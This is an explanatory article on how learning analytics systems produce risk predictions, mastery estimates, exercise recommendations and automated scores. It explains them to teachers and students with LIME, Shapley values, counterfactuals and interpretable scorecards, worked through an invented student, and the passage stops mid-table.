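# Explaining learning analytics to teachers and students

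## What learning analytics systems tell teachers and students

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about learners to understand and improve learning. Most of the data come from ordinary study, such as answers to exercises, clicks in an online course, essays and credits earned. Universities use these data to find students who may drop out, tutoring programs to choose the next exercise, and testing agencies to score written answers. The field's first formal definition, written in 2011, ended with "reporting" the data. In *Reimagining Learning Analytics*, Manly, Divjak and colleagues (2026) replaced that definition on behalf of the Society for Learning Analytics Research. The new one uses "interpretation and communication" instead of "reporting" and refers to "actionable" insights.

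Communication is difficult because many of these systems use models whose reasoning teachers and students cannot see. Users receive a label, a number or a next task, usually in one of four forms.

### Four kinds of output

A risk prediction is an estimate of whether a student will fail or leave. Moodle, an open-source platform for online courses, includes a model that makes such predictions. Its documentation page, *Students at risk of dropping out*, defines dropping out as showing no activity in the last quarter of a course. Using the activity log, the software scores how deeply the student took part in each forum, quiz or assignment (0 for never opening it, 5 for revising and resubmitting work) and how widely the student interacted with other people. It then compares both scores with the maximum for that activity. The result is a yes or no, which goes to the teacher by default. According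 to Moodle's *Analytics quick guide*, the teacher gets a notification about the students at risk, a page of each student's values with the low ones highlighted, and buttons to message the student or mark the prediction "Not applicable". Some institutions also use data from outside the activity log. The University of Tartu's *Mis on õpianalüütika töölaud ja mida sellega teha saab?*, a help page for its dashboard, groups the risk factors in its dropout model into performance, effort and academic background (including earlier schooling and admission results).

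A mastery estimate is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a student has a particular skill, such as dividing fractions. The system calculates it from her right and wrong answers. She gets more practice until the estimate reaches a threshold that people have chosen, often 0.95, and then moves on. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) examined 543 students of Rori, a maths tutor that runs on WhatsApp in several African countries. Students who finished a lesson with an estimate of 0.98 or above answered 83% of the next lesson's questions correctly, against 69% for those between 0.95 and 0.98. When the researchers adjusted for differences between students and between problems, the gap shrank to about four percentage points, which is still some reason to set a higher threshold.

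Students rarely see the decimal. In MATHia, a maths program for American schools, Carnegie Learning shows each skill as a ring that turns from blue to green, and warns students that the ring does not show their percentage of correct answers. Teachers see a column headed "Remediation Suggested", and Carnegie Learning's *Data-Driven Instruction* tells them to use it to find the skill that the most students lack and plan their teaching around that skill.

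Recommended exercises depend on a similar estimate. Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023), in *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, built a Belgian maths platform on the Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players. Every student has a rating L and every exercise a rating E, and the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − L)/400)).

The platform selects exercises where P, the estimated probability that the student answers correctly, is closest to 0.7, so that they are challenging but not too hard. For a student rated 1500, that means an exercise rated about 1353. A correct answer then raises her rating by 48 points, and a wrong one lowers it by 112 because it was less likely. The exercise's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. On the practice page, students read only that they will get the two exercises that best suit their level.

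Automatic scoring replaces or supplements human marking. In Texas, software scores written answers in the state's school tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), developers train the software on answers that people have already scored, and it must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. People also score at least a quarter of the answers, as well as any that the software scores with low confidence, and in those cases the human score stands. The student's report contains total points, a scale score and a performance level. Families who doubt a score can have the district request a human rescore, for a fee that the agency waives if the score changes.

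Such scores can have serious consequences. The Austin Chronicle reported that the agency had taken over four school districts because of low results on this exam. Yet a total score is hard to check. Teachers using a rubric judge organisation, evidence and other qualities separately, but *EssayCBM* (2025) points out that most scoring models produce a final score without showing any such judgments. Even when the software agrees with human markers, that agreement doesn't show what it responds to in an essay. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) treats this as an unsolved question for essay scorers built on large language models.

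The four outputs differ in how much harm a mistake can do. A badly chosen exercise wastes a few minutes, while a wrong exam score or a missed warning can alter a student's path. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, argue that high-stakes uses need explanation most. They object that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most educational AI in its high-risk class, and ask for finer categories so that paperwork does not hold back harmless practice software.

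### From student data to a probability

All these systems need features, the measured inputs to a model. For a risk prediction, a feature might be the number of quizzes a student attempted or how long after release she watched each lecture. To train the model, developers use an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit past students' known results as closely as possible. They then apply the model to current students. The output is usually a probability. If the model is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 students given a 0.40 probability of passing go on to pass.

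In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) computed 42 features for each student in each week of five large online courses. The features covered regularity of study, engagement, use of the video controls, and participation in scheduled videos and quizzes. Ten weeks of a course therefore give 420 numbers per student. A neural network used these features to predict a single number, the student's probability of passing.

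Researchers call such a network a black box, even though a developer can print every weight. Each input passes through many weights and mixes with the other inputs at each layer, so no single weight stands for "quizzes" or "late videos". Large sets of decision trees are also hard to interpret, but for a different reason. A teacher can follow one small tree as a flowchart, but a random forest combines the answers of perhaps hundreds of trees, each grown on a different sample of the data, and nobody can hold them all in mind. *Explainable Learning Analytics* (De Laet, Millecamp and colleagues, 2020) names both deep learning and random forests as sources of this opacity.

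An interpretable model is one that people can follow from its own structure. A post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate method produces after a model has made its prediction. The wider vocabulary is unsettled. Kieser and colleagues wrote a chapter that tries to sort it out, but had to add a note after publication saying that they had mislabelled "interpretability" as "explainability".

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance* (2025) makes the usual distinction between global explanations, which describe how a model behaves as a whole, and local explanations, which account for a single prediction. The two can identify different main factors. For example, regular study may be the strongest influence on the model's predictions across a class of 200, while one student's low estimate comes almost entirely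 from missed quizzes. A tutor about to speak to that student needs the local explanation, while a head of department reviewing the model needs the global one.

A system's good average performance is little guide to how reliable its prediction is for one student. Kieser and colleagues give the example of an invented warning system tested on 1,000 students, of whom 50 failed their final physics exam. The system flagged 80 students, and 30 of those failed. It therefore missed 20 of the 50 who needed help, and most of its warnings were false alarms. Its accuracy was still 93%, although predicting that everybody would pass would have scored 95%. A teacher who receives one of the 80 warnings can work out that 37.5% of flagged students fail, but she has to decide whether to send this particular student to summer school, and the prediction may be much more certain for some students than for others.

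### Lena's prediction

Lena, an invented student, is halfway through an online course. Her college's model uses three features: quizzes attempted, videos watched on time and regularity of study. These are simplified versions of features Swamy and colleagues used. The model gives Lena a 0.40 probability of passing, compared with 0.70 for a student whose values on all three features are typical of the class.

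Lena's teacher would want to know what accounts for the gap of 0.30, how uncertain the model's prediction is, and whether the inputs are right. She may have downloaded the videos and watched them on the train, or been ill for two weeks, and the log would look the same as if she had lost interest. The teacher then has to decide whether to write to her, offer a tutorial or leave her alone, and there are perhaps a dozen other students on the list.

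Lena's questions are more personal. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education* (Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues, 2022) describes learning software in which a student who gets a hint can open a tab headed "Why am I predicted to be lower learning?" The paper also lists questions that students might ask about the record a system keeps of them, such as what raw data it contains and where those data come from. Lena would probably also ask what would bring the number up and whom she can tell if it is wrong.

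The model's estimate is based partly on the fact that students who attempt more quizzes tend to pass, but this doesn't show that attempting quizzes makes them pass. If Lena clicks through five quizzes tonight to raise her estimate, it may go up without her knowing the subject any better.

### Six design questions

Khosravi and colleagues organise such concerns in a framework called XAI-ED (explainable AI in education), with six aspects that the makers of an educational tool should settle.

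| Aspect | What the makers decide | In Lena's case |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Who needs an explanation | Lena, her teacher, perhaps an administrator |
| Benefits | What each person should gain from it | Grounds for the teacher to accept or overrule the warning; more control for Lena over her studies |
| Ways of presenting | Whole model or one prediction; scores, examples, comparisons or counterfactuals | Her three features ranked by influence, or a statement of what would have to be different for her to get another result |
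| Model classes | Which kind of model makes the prediction | A small decision tree, or a neural network with a post-hoc method |
| Interface design | How the screen takes shape, and with whose help | Whether teachers and students help to design the dashboard |
| Pitfalls | How the explanation could mislead or backfire | Lena opens quizzes only to raise the count |

The answers depend on one another. In one of the paper's cases, a dashboard for nursing simulations, teachers wanted to adjust the rules behind the feedback, for example to be gentler with first-year students. The nursing students did not feel in a position to change the rules, but they liked seeing what they were expected to do in the task. A single screen for both groups would have served one of them badly. The pitfall in the last row also occurs in practice. On RiPPLE, a practice platform that shows students an estimate of their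 competence, some students said they skipped questions they were unsure of to avoid losing rating points.

The paper advises developers to start with a simple, interpretable model and add complexity gradually, measuring both accuracy and interpretability at each step. Complex models often perform no better than simple ones on moderately sized datasets.

### Five tests of an explanation

XAI-ED is a design guide, so a college that has followed it still needs five tests to find out whether the explanation on Lena's screen is any good.

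Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model computed. An explanation that attributes the network's output to Lena's irregular study is unfaithful if the output was actually based on her missed quizzes, even if the explanation sounds sensible. The survey *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (2026) warns that post-hoc explanations may not reflect the model's internal reasoning.

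Understandability is how well the intended user grasps the explanation. A faithful explanation of a network with 420 inputs could be a page of decimals that teachers would not read to the end. It also matters whether users rate an explanation themselves or are tested on it, because people who rate it as clear may still misunderstand it.

An explanation should also produce appropriate trust, so that people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Ooge and colleagues describe trust as a belief that may not match how trustworthy a system is. Even a clear, faithful explanation can worsen this mismatch. For example, Lena's teacher reads that she watched no videos on time, finds this convincing, and never asks about the train.

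An explanation is actionable if it points to something the user can do. De Laet and colleagues give the example of a model that shows male students failing more often. This finding may be true, clear and rightly believed, but it gives an individual student nothing to change. Mansi et al. (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, found that writers on learning analytics stretch the term to cover self-reflection, trust and a sense of agency, as well as steps that improve results in class.

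The last test is the effect on learning. Lena may understand the advice, believe it, act on it and learn no more than before.

Passing one test is therefore no evidence that an explanation will pass the next, and experiments support this. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared actionable explanations of a software agent's recommendations with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but give no information about how the agent reached its result. Actionable explanations improved users' scores on the task. The survey answers did not show this difference, so a study that relied on surveys alone might have concluded that placebos worked just as well and that neither was better than no explanation. The participants were not students in a course, but much research on educational dashboards relies on similar questionnaires.

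### Four views

Researchers disagree about which approach to explanation to focus on, though some projects combine several. Some would keep the accurate black-box model and explain its predictions afterwards, for instance with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. Others would use a model that people can read in the first place. Swamy (2025) recommends this in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, after finding that post-hoc methods disagreed about the same students. A third group focuses less on the model than on the wording, and would translate the model's output into the language a teacher uses with a class. A fourth group thinks Lena and her teacher should be able to question the result and change it, so that the evening she spent watching videos on the train can count.

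## Explaining a complex model after it has made its prediction

Most recent research keeps the complex model and adds an explanation to each prediction afterwards. Gunasekara and Saarela (2024), in *Explainability in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, examined ten earlier reviews of the field and found that older studies tended to favour decision trees, because people can read them, while newer ones tend to use complex models with post-hoc methods. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP, which give each feature a score, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would lead to a different result.

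### The case for explaining afterwards

Post-hoc methods let a developer train the most accurate model available and explain its predictions separately. The argument for them is that if a college chooses a less accurate model because staff can understand it, some students who need help will not get it, and a clear explanation of a wrong prediction will not help them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, observes that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret.

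Some researchers think this removes the conflict altogether. Rane, Virdee and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable AI framework for enhancing pedagogical decision-making through learning analytics*, report predicting student performance with 96.12% accuracy "while maintaining full explainability" through SHAP and LIME. "Full explainability" overstates what these methods provide. Both produce scores for any model, good or bad, so having the scores does not show that a teacher could learn anything from them. None of the ten reviews that Gunasekara and Saarela examined discussed how to measure the quality of an explanation.

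The gain in accuracy can also be small. *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R* (Le, Abel and Laforge, 2026) compared several models on records from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. It measured them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random student who passed above a random student who failed. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.898. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, reached 0.884. The complex model thus put 14 more of every 1,000 such pairs of students in the right order. A college might still want that improvement, and the gap could be larger on other data.

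The second argument is convenience, and it holds even where the gain in accuracy is small. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a college can use it on a vendor's model that it cannot inspect. If the college later replaces that model, the explanations on the dashboard can keep the same form. Staff can also use LIME to compare two candidate models, which sometimes exposes a fault that doesn't show in the accuracy figures. In one example from the paper, a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% of new posts right. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A similar check might show that an essay scorer gives higher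 marks for a stock phrase.

A post-hoc method explains each student's prediction, even when the model is too large for anyone to read. In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a separate neural network for each of nine university courses, using 110 features per student per week. They then used LIME and SHAP to reduce these to a ranking of the features that mattered most to an individual student's prediction. Two students with the same low predicted probability can get quite different rankings, so a tutor would want to talk to them about different things.

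### LIME: a simple model around one student

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on the fact that a short enough piece of a curve looks almost straight. A neural network may be complicated over the whole class, but for students who closely resemble Lena, a simple weighted sum may come close to its output. LIME finds that weighted sum in five steps.

LIME first makes altered copies of Lena's record. It can do this by replacing some of her values with ones typical of her class, whereas for text it deletes words. Each of the three features in Lena's record is either kept or replaced, so there are only eight versions, including the original. With more features, LIME has to draw a random sample of versions, often several thousand.

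Next, it runs the college's model on every version and records the output. It then gives each version a weight according to how close it is to the real Lena, using the formula

weight = exp(−D²/σ²),

where D is the distance from her record and σ is a width that the developer chooses. In the table below, the width is such that the weight halves with every value replaced.

| Lena's own values kept | Model's output | Weight |
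|---|---|---|
| Quizzes, timeliness, regularity | 0.40 | 1 |
| Quizzes, timeliness | 0.42 | 1/2 |
| Quizzes, regularity | 0.53 | 1/2 |
| Timeliness, regularity | 0.60 | 1/2 |
| Quizzes | 0.55 | 1/4 |
| Timeliness | 0.60 | 1/4 |
| Regularity | 0.70 | 1/4 |
| None | 0.70 | 1/8 |

In the fourth step, the software fits a simple model to these eight outputs. It looks for the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible, so a mistake on a version close to Lena counts for more than a mistake on a distant one. The result is

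estimate = 0.722 − 0.183 Q − 0.120 T − 0.013 R,

where Q, T and R are 1 if the version keeps Lena's own value for quizzes, timeliness or regularity, and 0 if it has the typical value.

The last step is to read the coefficients. Lena's low number of quizzes counts most against her, her late videos come second, and her irregular study hardly matters. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of features in the explanation, because nobody can take in hundreds of them. With a limit of two, the explanation would leave out Lena's irregular study.

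The simple model gives 0.406 for Lena and the complex model gives 0.40, so the fit is good here. The largest error, 0.022, is on the version that keeps none of her values, which LIME weights least. The fit can be worse for other students. If the complex model is strongly non-linear even among close neighbours, no weighted sum will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and reporting it to the user with the explanation.

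The scores also depend on choices that a teacher never sees. If the developer made the width so narrow that only versions with a single replaced value counted, the three coefficients would approach −0.20, −0.13 and −0.02. The order stays the same here, but in other cases it could change. Sampling adds more variation, because two runs on the same student may use different altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that people can easily overlook this kind of uncertainty when they use LIME to decide whether to trust a model.

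### Shapley values

LIME's three coefficients for Lena add up to about −0.32, but the gap between her prediction and the typical student's is −0.30. Shapley values add up to the gap exactly. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. When Shapley values explain a prediction, the features are the players and the gap is the payoff.

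The calculation uses the same eight outputs. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have Lena's values and the others have values typical of the class. The output is 0.70 with none of her values and 0.40 with all three. If we put in her values one at a time, we can see how much each step changes the output on the way from 0.70 to 0.40.

The size of each step depends on the order in which the features are added. Lena's late videos lower the output by 0.10 if they are added first, from 0.70 to 0.60, but by 0.13 if they are added after her missed quizzes, from 0.55 to 0.42. Together, the two problems lower the output by 0.03 more than the sum of their separate effects, and there is no obvious reason to assign that extra 0.03 to one feature instead of the other. Shapley's solution averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

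| Order | Quizzes | Timeliness | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, T, R | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Q, R, T | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| T, Q, R | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| T, R, Q | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| R, Q, T | −0.17 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| R, T, Q | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.115 | −0.010 |

Every row adds up to −0.30, so the averages do too. The general formula for the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

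φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For Lena's quizzes, the formula gives

(1/3)(−0.15) + (1/6)(−0.18) + (1/6)(−0.17) + (1/3)(−0.20) = −0.175.

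Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature scores with three properties. The scores add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero (missingness). If developers change the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score does not fall (consistency). LIME generally lacks local accuracy or consistency, because its weights are a matter of judgment.

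This result is the main reason for SHAP's reputation as the principled choice. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes v as given, and someone has to decide what replaces the features that are left out. Lena's scores compare her with a typical member of her class. The college could instead compare her with students who only just passed. If those students had attempted as few quizzes as she did, her quizzes would get a score of zero, although neither Lena nor the model had changed. Both sets of scores would be correct Shapley values, but for different comparisons, so a dashboard should make clear which comparison it uses.

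### Why SHAP software approximates

Lena's table needed eight runs of the model, and each additional feature doubles that number. A model with 42 features has about 4.4 trillion combinations. With 420 features, the number of combinations is 127 digits long, which is more than any computer can work through.

A second problem is that most models cannot run with a value missing, so the software has to fill the gap. SHAP's definition calls for the model's average output over students who share the values already in the set. For example, once the set includes Lena's low number of quiz attempts, the average should cover other students who attempted few quizzes. That average is hard to estimate from a limited number of records, so software often treats the features as independent and fills the gap with values from any student. Using one typical value for each feature, as in Lena's table, is even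 simpler, but it matches the definition only if the features are independent and the model is linear. Features in student data are often not independent, since students who study regularly also tend to do the quizzes.

Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, runs the model on only a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does. A formula, instead of a developer's judgment, sets how much each combination counts in the fit. Combinations that contain very few or nearly all of the student's own values count most. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting to every combination this way gives the exact Shapley values, so fitting to a sample gives an estimate.

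Faster methods exist for particular kinds of model. *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction* (Lu, Rajendra and colleagues, 2026) used Gradient SHAP on a neural network. Gradient SHAP starts from the records of other students, moves in a straight line towards the record of the student in question, and adds up how steeply the output changes with each feature along the way. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's Shapley value is simply its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the student's value and the average.

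### What a teacher sees in a SHAP plot

Teachers usually see Shapley values in a chart. A waterfall plot for Lena starts at a line marked 0.70. A bar labelled with her number of quizzes runs left to 0.525, the bar for timeliness continues to 0.41, and a very short bar for regularity ends at 0.40. By default, SHAP colours bars blue if they lower the output and red if they raise it, so all of Lena's are blue.

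A teacher needs some statistics to read this picture correctly, even though it looks simple. She could easily mistake the reference point of 0.70 for a pass mark or for Lena's own probability last month. She also has to know which outcome the model predicts. Blue is bad news here because Lena's model estimates the chance of passing, but red would be bad news if the model estimated the chance of failing.

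The units can also cause trouble. For many models built from decision trees, the software gives scores in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. On that scale, a typical student is at 0.85 and Lena is at −0.41. The gap is about −1.25, which makes no sense to someone expecting probabilities.

A bar's length is not a forecast of how much the model's output would change, though it is easily read as one. If Lena did as many quizzes as her classmates and her other values stayed the same, the output would rise by 0.20, to 0.60, according to the table of outputs. Her quizzes bar is 0.175 long because the Shapley value is an average over six orders, and only two of them put quizzes last, after her other values. Even the 0.20 describes a change in the model's output, not in Lena's real chance of passing.

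The plot also does not show how certain the prediction is. Its three decimal places may suggest more precision than a model trained on a few hundred students can have.

### From one student to the whole class

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that local explanations can be combined into a global one. Lu and colleagues did this for a computer science course with 42 assessments. For each assessment, they averaged the size of its attribution score over the students in the test group, ignoring the plus or minus signs. If the signs were kept, a feature that raises the output by 0.10 for half the class and lowers it by 0.10 for the other half would average zero, although it affects everyone.

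Permutation importance ranks a model's inputs without using local scores. Saqr and López-Pernas demonstrate it in their tutorial *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Education*, using a model that predicts final grades from 11 measures of online activity. The software shuffles one column of the data, so that each student gets somebody else's value, and measures how much worse the predictions become. If they get no worse, the model made little use of that column. The most important measures were forum contributions, regular visits to the course page, and the number and length of study sessions. However, the model accounted for only about 41% of the variation in grades, so the ranking leaves out whatever determines the rest.

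A partial dependence plot shows how the model's predictions change with one input, such as the number of quizzes attempted, which neither kind of ranking does. To draw one for quizzes, the software sets every student's quiz count to zero, leaves their other values alone and averages the predictions. It repeats this for one quiz, two quizzes and so on, and joins the averages into a curve. If the curve rises steeply up to five quizzes and then flattens, a sixth quiz adds little to the average prediction. Because the curve is an average, it can hide groups of students for whom the model behaves differently. The average can also include students who could hardly exist, such as one who attempted every quiz and never opened the course.

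### Counterfactual explanations

Feature scores describe how the model arrived at Lena's result, but she may be more interested in what would have changed it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes answering that question directly. In its example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can use this without knowing anything about the model.

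To find such an explanation, the software solves an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ τ and x′ ∈ A.

Here x is the student's real record, x′ is an altered one, and d measures how far apart they are. The model is f, and τ is the threshold for a better result. A is the set of records that the designers accept as plausible and achievable for the student. The task is to find the smallest acceptable change that moves the model's prediction across the threshold.

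Suppose Lena's college sends a warning when the probability of passing is below 0.50. If she had attempted as many quizzes as a typical classmate, with everything else unchanged, the model would have given her 0.60. If she had watched as many videos on time as a typical classmate, it would have given her 0.53. Typical regularity would have brought her only to 0.42. Changing either quiz attempts or on-time video viewing alone would therefore have put her above the threshold. Which of these changes is smaller depends on the measure of distance. They tie if distance is the number of features changed, but a measure based on hours of work might favour either one.

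The first answer is more useful to Lena, because she is halfway through the course and can't change when she watched the earlier videos. If the log is wrong because she watched them on the train, the second answer is also advice she has already followed.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recognised that the closest answer may not be the most helpful, and suggested giving people several. A later method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), searches for a set of answers at once, favouring those that reach the desired result, stay close to the student's record and differ from one another. For Lena, it should ideally return both the quizzes and the videos.

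The search method depends on the model. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that the original method and DiCE follow the slope of the model's output towards the threshold in small steps. This works for neural networks. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so it has no slope to follow. Other methods therefore test combinations of changes or start from a real student who got the better result.

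Unlike feature scores, counterfactuals also depend on the threshold. Lu and colleagues chose theirs based on staffing. Their course had nine hours of scheduled support a week, and they preferred missing a few struggling students to spreading those hours over a long list. The threshold affects the advice as well as the length of the list. If Lena's college moved its threshold from 0.50 to 0.55, only a change in quizzes would work on its own. At 0.65, she would need typical values for both quizzes and timeliness.

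Researchers can turn counterfactuals into feature scores. Lu and colleagues count how often a feature changes across the valid counterfactuals. In Lena's case, quizzes and timeliness would each score one half and regularity would score zero, whereas SHAP scores quizzes well above the rest. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* instead scores a feature by how far it has to move relative to its usual range. These methods measure different things, so they often give conflicting results for the same student.

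### What the software may change

If any feature can change, the smallest change that crosses the threshold may be useless or insulting. A model trained on past results might give Lena a better prediction if she were 22 instead of 35, or if she had got higher grades at school. Designers therefore decide in advance that some features must stay the same.

*The Actionable Explanations for Student Success Prediction Models* (Cavus and Kuzilek, 2024) is the first benchmark of counterfactual methods for learning analytics. Cavus and Kuzilek trained a random forest on 1,108 Open University students to predict who would pass the last assignment of a science and technology course. They held eight of the model's 14 features constant, including gender, age, disability, region and earlier assessment results, so the methods could change only the number of credits a student was taking and five counts of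 clicks. They then ran four variants of three methods on the 12 students the model predicted would fail.

| Method | How it searches | Counterfactuals found | Average features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, fewest changes | Starts from a similar real student and changes as few features as possible | 19 | 1 |
| MOC | Balances several goals at once | 191 | 1.62 |
| NICE, closest record | Starts from a similar real student and stays as close as possible | 39 | 1.95 |
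| WhatIf | Returns the most similar real student with the better result | 120 | 8.69 |

Cavus and Kuzilek preferred the first version of NICE because one change is easier to follow than nine. MOC offered many more options, but some did not reach the desired result. WhatIf's answers are always realistic because each one is an actual student. However, WhatIf changed an average of 8.69 features when the design left only six free, so it appears to have also altered some that were supposed to stay fixed.

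Twelve students are too few to settle which method is best. The study also excluded everyone who withdrew or failed to submit an assignment, the students a warning system most needs to reach. Even from the explanations that did best, a student may learn that more clicks on the discussion forum would change her prediction, but not what to do there.

*KTCF* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) is a newer comparison that concerns mastery estimates. It used a neural network that predicts from a student's past answers whether she will get the next question right. For 200 maths students who had answered more than 45% of their questions wrongly, the methods searched for counterfactuals, which here are changes to the record of answers that would turn a predicted wrong answer into a right one. The method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found no valid counterfactual for 27.5% of the students, and DiCE found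 none for 12%. Many of the changes they did propose were absurd. On average, the Wachter method altered 67 of about 200 answers, and 41 of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

KTCF prevents this with a mask that allows changes only to wrong answers. It also penalises changes to topics that are far from the target on a map of how maths topics are connected. Its best version found a valid counterfactual for 93% of students and altered 50 answers on average. For one student struggling with leap years, it listed four other topics to revise, among them calendar cycles and division with remainders. The older method listed 13, including magic squares.

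This is clearly better, but 50 answers is still a quarter of the student's record, and nobody can change past answers. Kim and colleagues take "these answers would have to be right" to mean "revise these topics". This is sensible, although the model was never tested on students who revised. They plan a study with real users.

Le and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building counterfactuals from future actions. Their system takes a student's record 14 or 7 days before an assessment and chooses from a short list of actions, such as reviewing quizzes, revisiting pages or attending a support session. Each action is assigned a burden, and the system looks for the least burdensome plan that raises the predicted chance of passing above the threshold. A separate check rejects plans that exceed the limit on total burden, cannot be finished before the deadline or change a fixed trait.

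The system produced 127,972 plans for Open University students, averaging about one action each, and all of them passed these checks. Le and colleagues then took 200 cases and added a rule that the materials in the plan had to be available at the time. One plan in eight failed because it included an activity that the course was not offering that week.

On average, a plan raised the predicted probability of passing by 0.38, which is a lot for roughly one action. Le and colleagues do not claim that students who followed the plans would actually do better. The advice was also sensitive to model updates. The plans scored 0.66 for stability when the researchers added small random errors to the students' data, but only 0.23 when they retrained the model. A student could therefore complete her plan and find that it was no longer enough under the next version of the model.

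## Using models that people can read directly

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods explain the college's model without changing it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a prediction can seriously harm someone, developers should instead build a model that people can read directly. Her examples come mostly from courts and hospitals, but researchers in education have taken up her argument.

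### The argument against explaining a hidden model

If an explanation matched a complex model in every case, the college could use the explanation to make its predictions and would not need the model. Any simpler account must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of students, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a tutor looking at Lena's screen cannot tell whether she is one of them.

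This applies most directly to LIME, which fits a second model to the predictions of the first. Exact Shapley values are correct by their own definition, but they reduce the eight outputs in Lena's table to three numbers. Rudin would call such results summaries of predictions, because "explanation" implies an account of how the model calculated them.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A college could make the same mistake with Lena, because students who study irregularly also tend to skip quizzes.

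She also objects that a hidden model is hard to combine with facts from outside the database. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to do that themselves, and some may not know they need to. Lena's tutor has the same difficulty if he hears about the train, because he cannot tell how much the late videos lowered her estimate or whether the model already accounts for downloads.

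Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis (2018), in *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning*, add reasons specific to teaching. They count education as high-stakes too, because a tutoring program's decisions can affect a child's learning for years. Explaining why an answer is wrong is often part of the lesson, and a program cannot do that if nobody can read its reasoning. They also expect students to follow advice more willingly if they can see the reasons for it, but admit that researchers had not yet systematically studied who needs explanations and when.

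Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, accept the case against post-hoc methods, but they want neural networks with a readable structure rather than a return to decision trees. They think an explanation should arrive within seconds, reflect what the model did, suggest an action, make sense to people outside computer science and stay much the same for similar students. In their view, post-hoc methods fall short on all five, and some take tens of minutes to run.

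### Trees and scorecards

A small decision tree is the easiest model to read. Lena's college might use one with two conditions. If a student has attempted at least six of the ten quizzes so far, the college sends no warning. If she hasn't, her tutor gets a warning unless she has watched at least half the videos on time. Lena meets neither condition, and her tutor can see at once that her irregular study played no part in the warning.

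Trees do not stay small by themselves. The standard algorithms add one question at a time, and according to Rudin they might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Newer methods look for the model that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each added rule. At 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least one case in every hundred. Finding the best list of rules is a hard search problem, but an algorithm called CORELS solved it in under a minute for a set of criminal records from Florida. The resulting list had three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, and predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs.

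A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few conditions and adds them up. Doctors have used hand-made ones for decades, and software can now choose the conditions and points from data. Here is an invented scorecard for Lena's course.

| Halfway through the course, the student has | Points available | Lena's points |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted at least six of the ten quizzes | 3 | 0 |
| Watched at least half the videos on time | 2 | 0 |
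| Studied in at least four of the five weeks | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 |

A second table turns the total into a probability of passing, using the formula P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.39 − 0.21 × score)).

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
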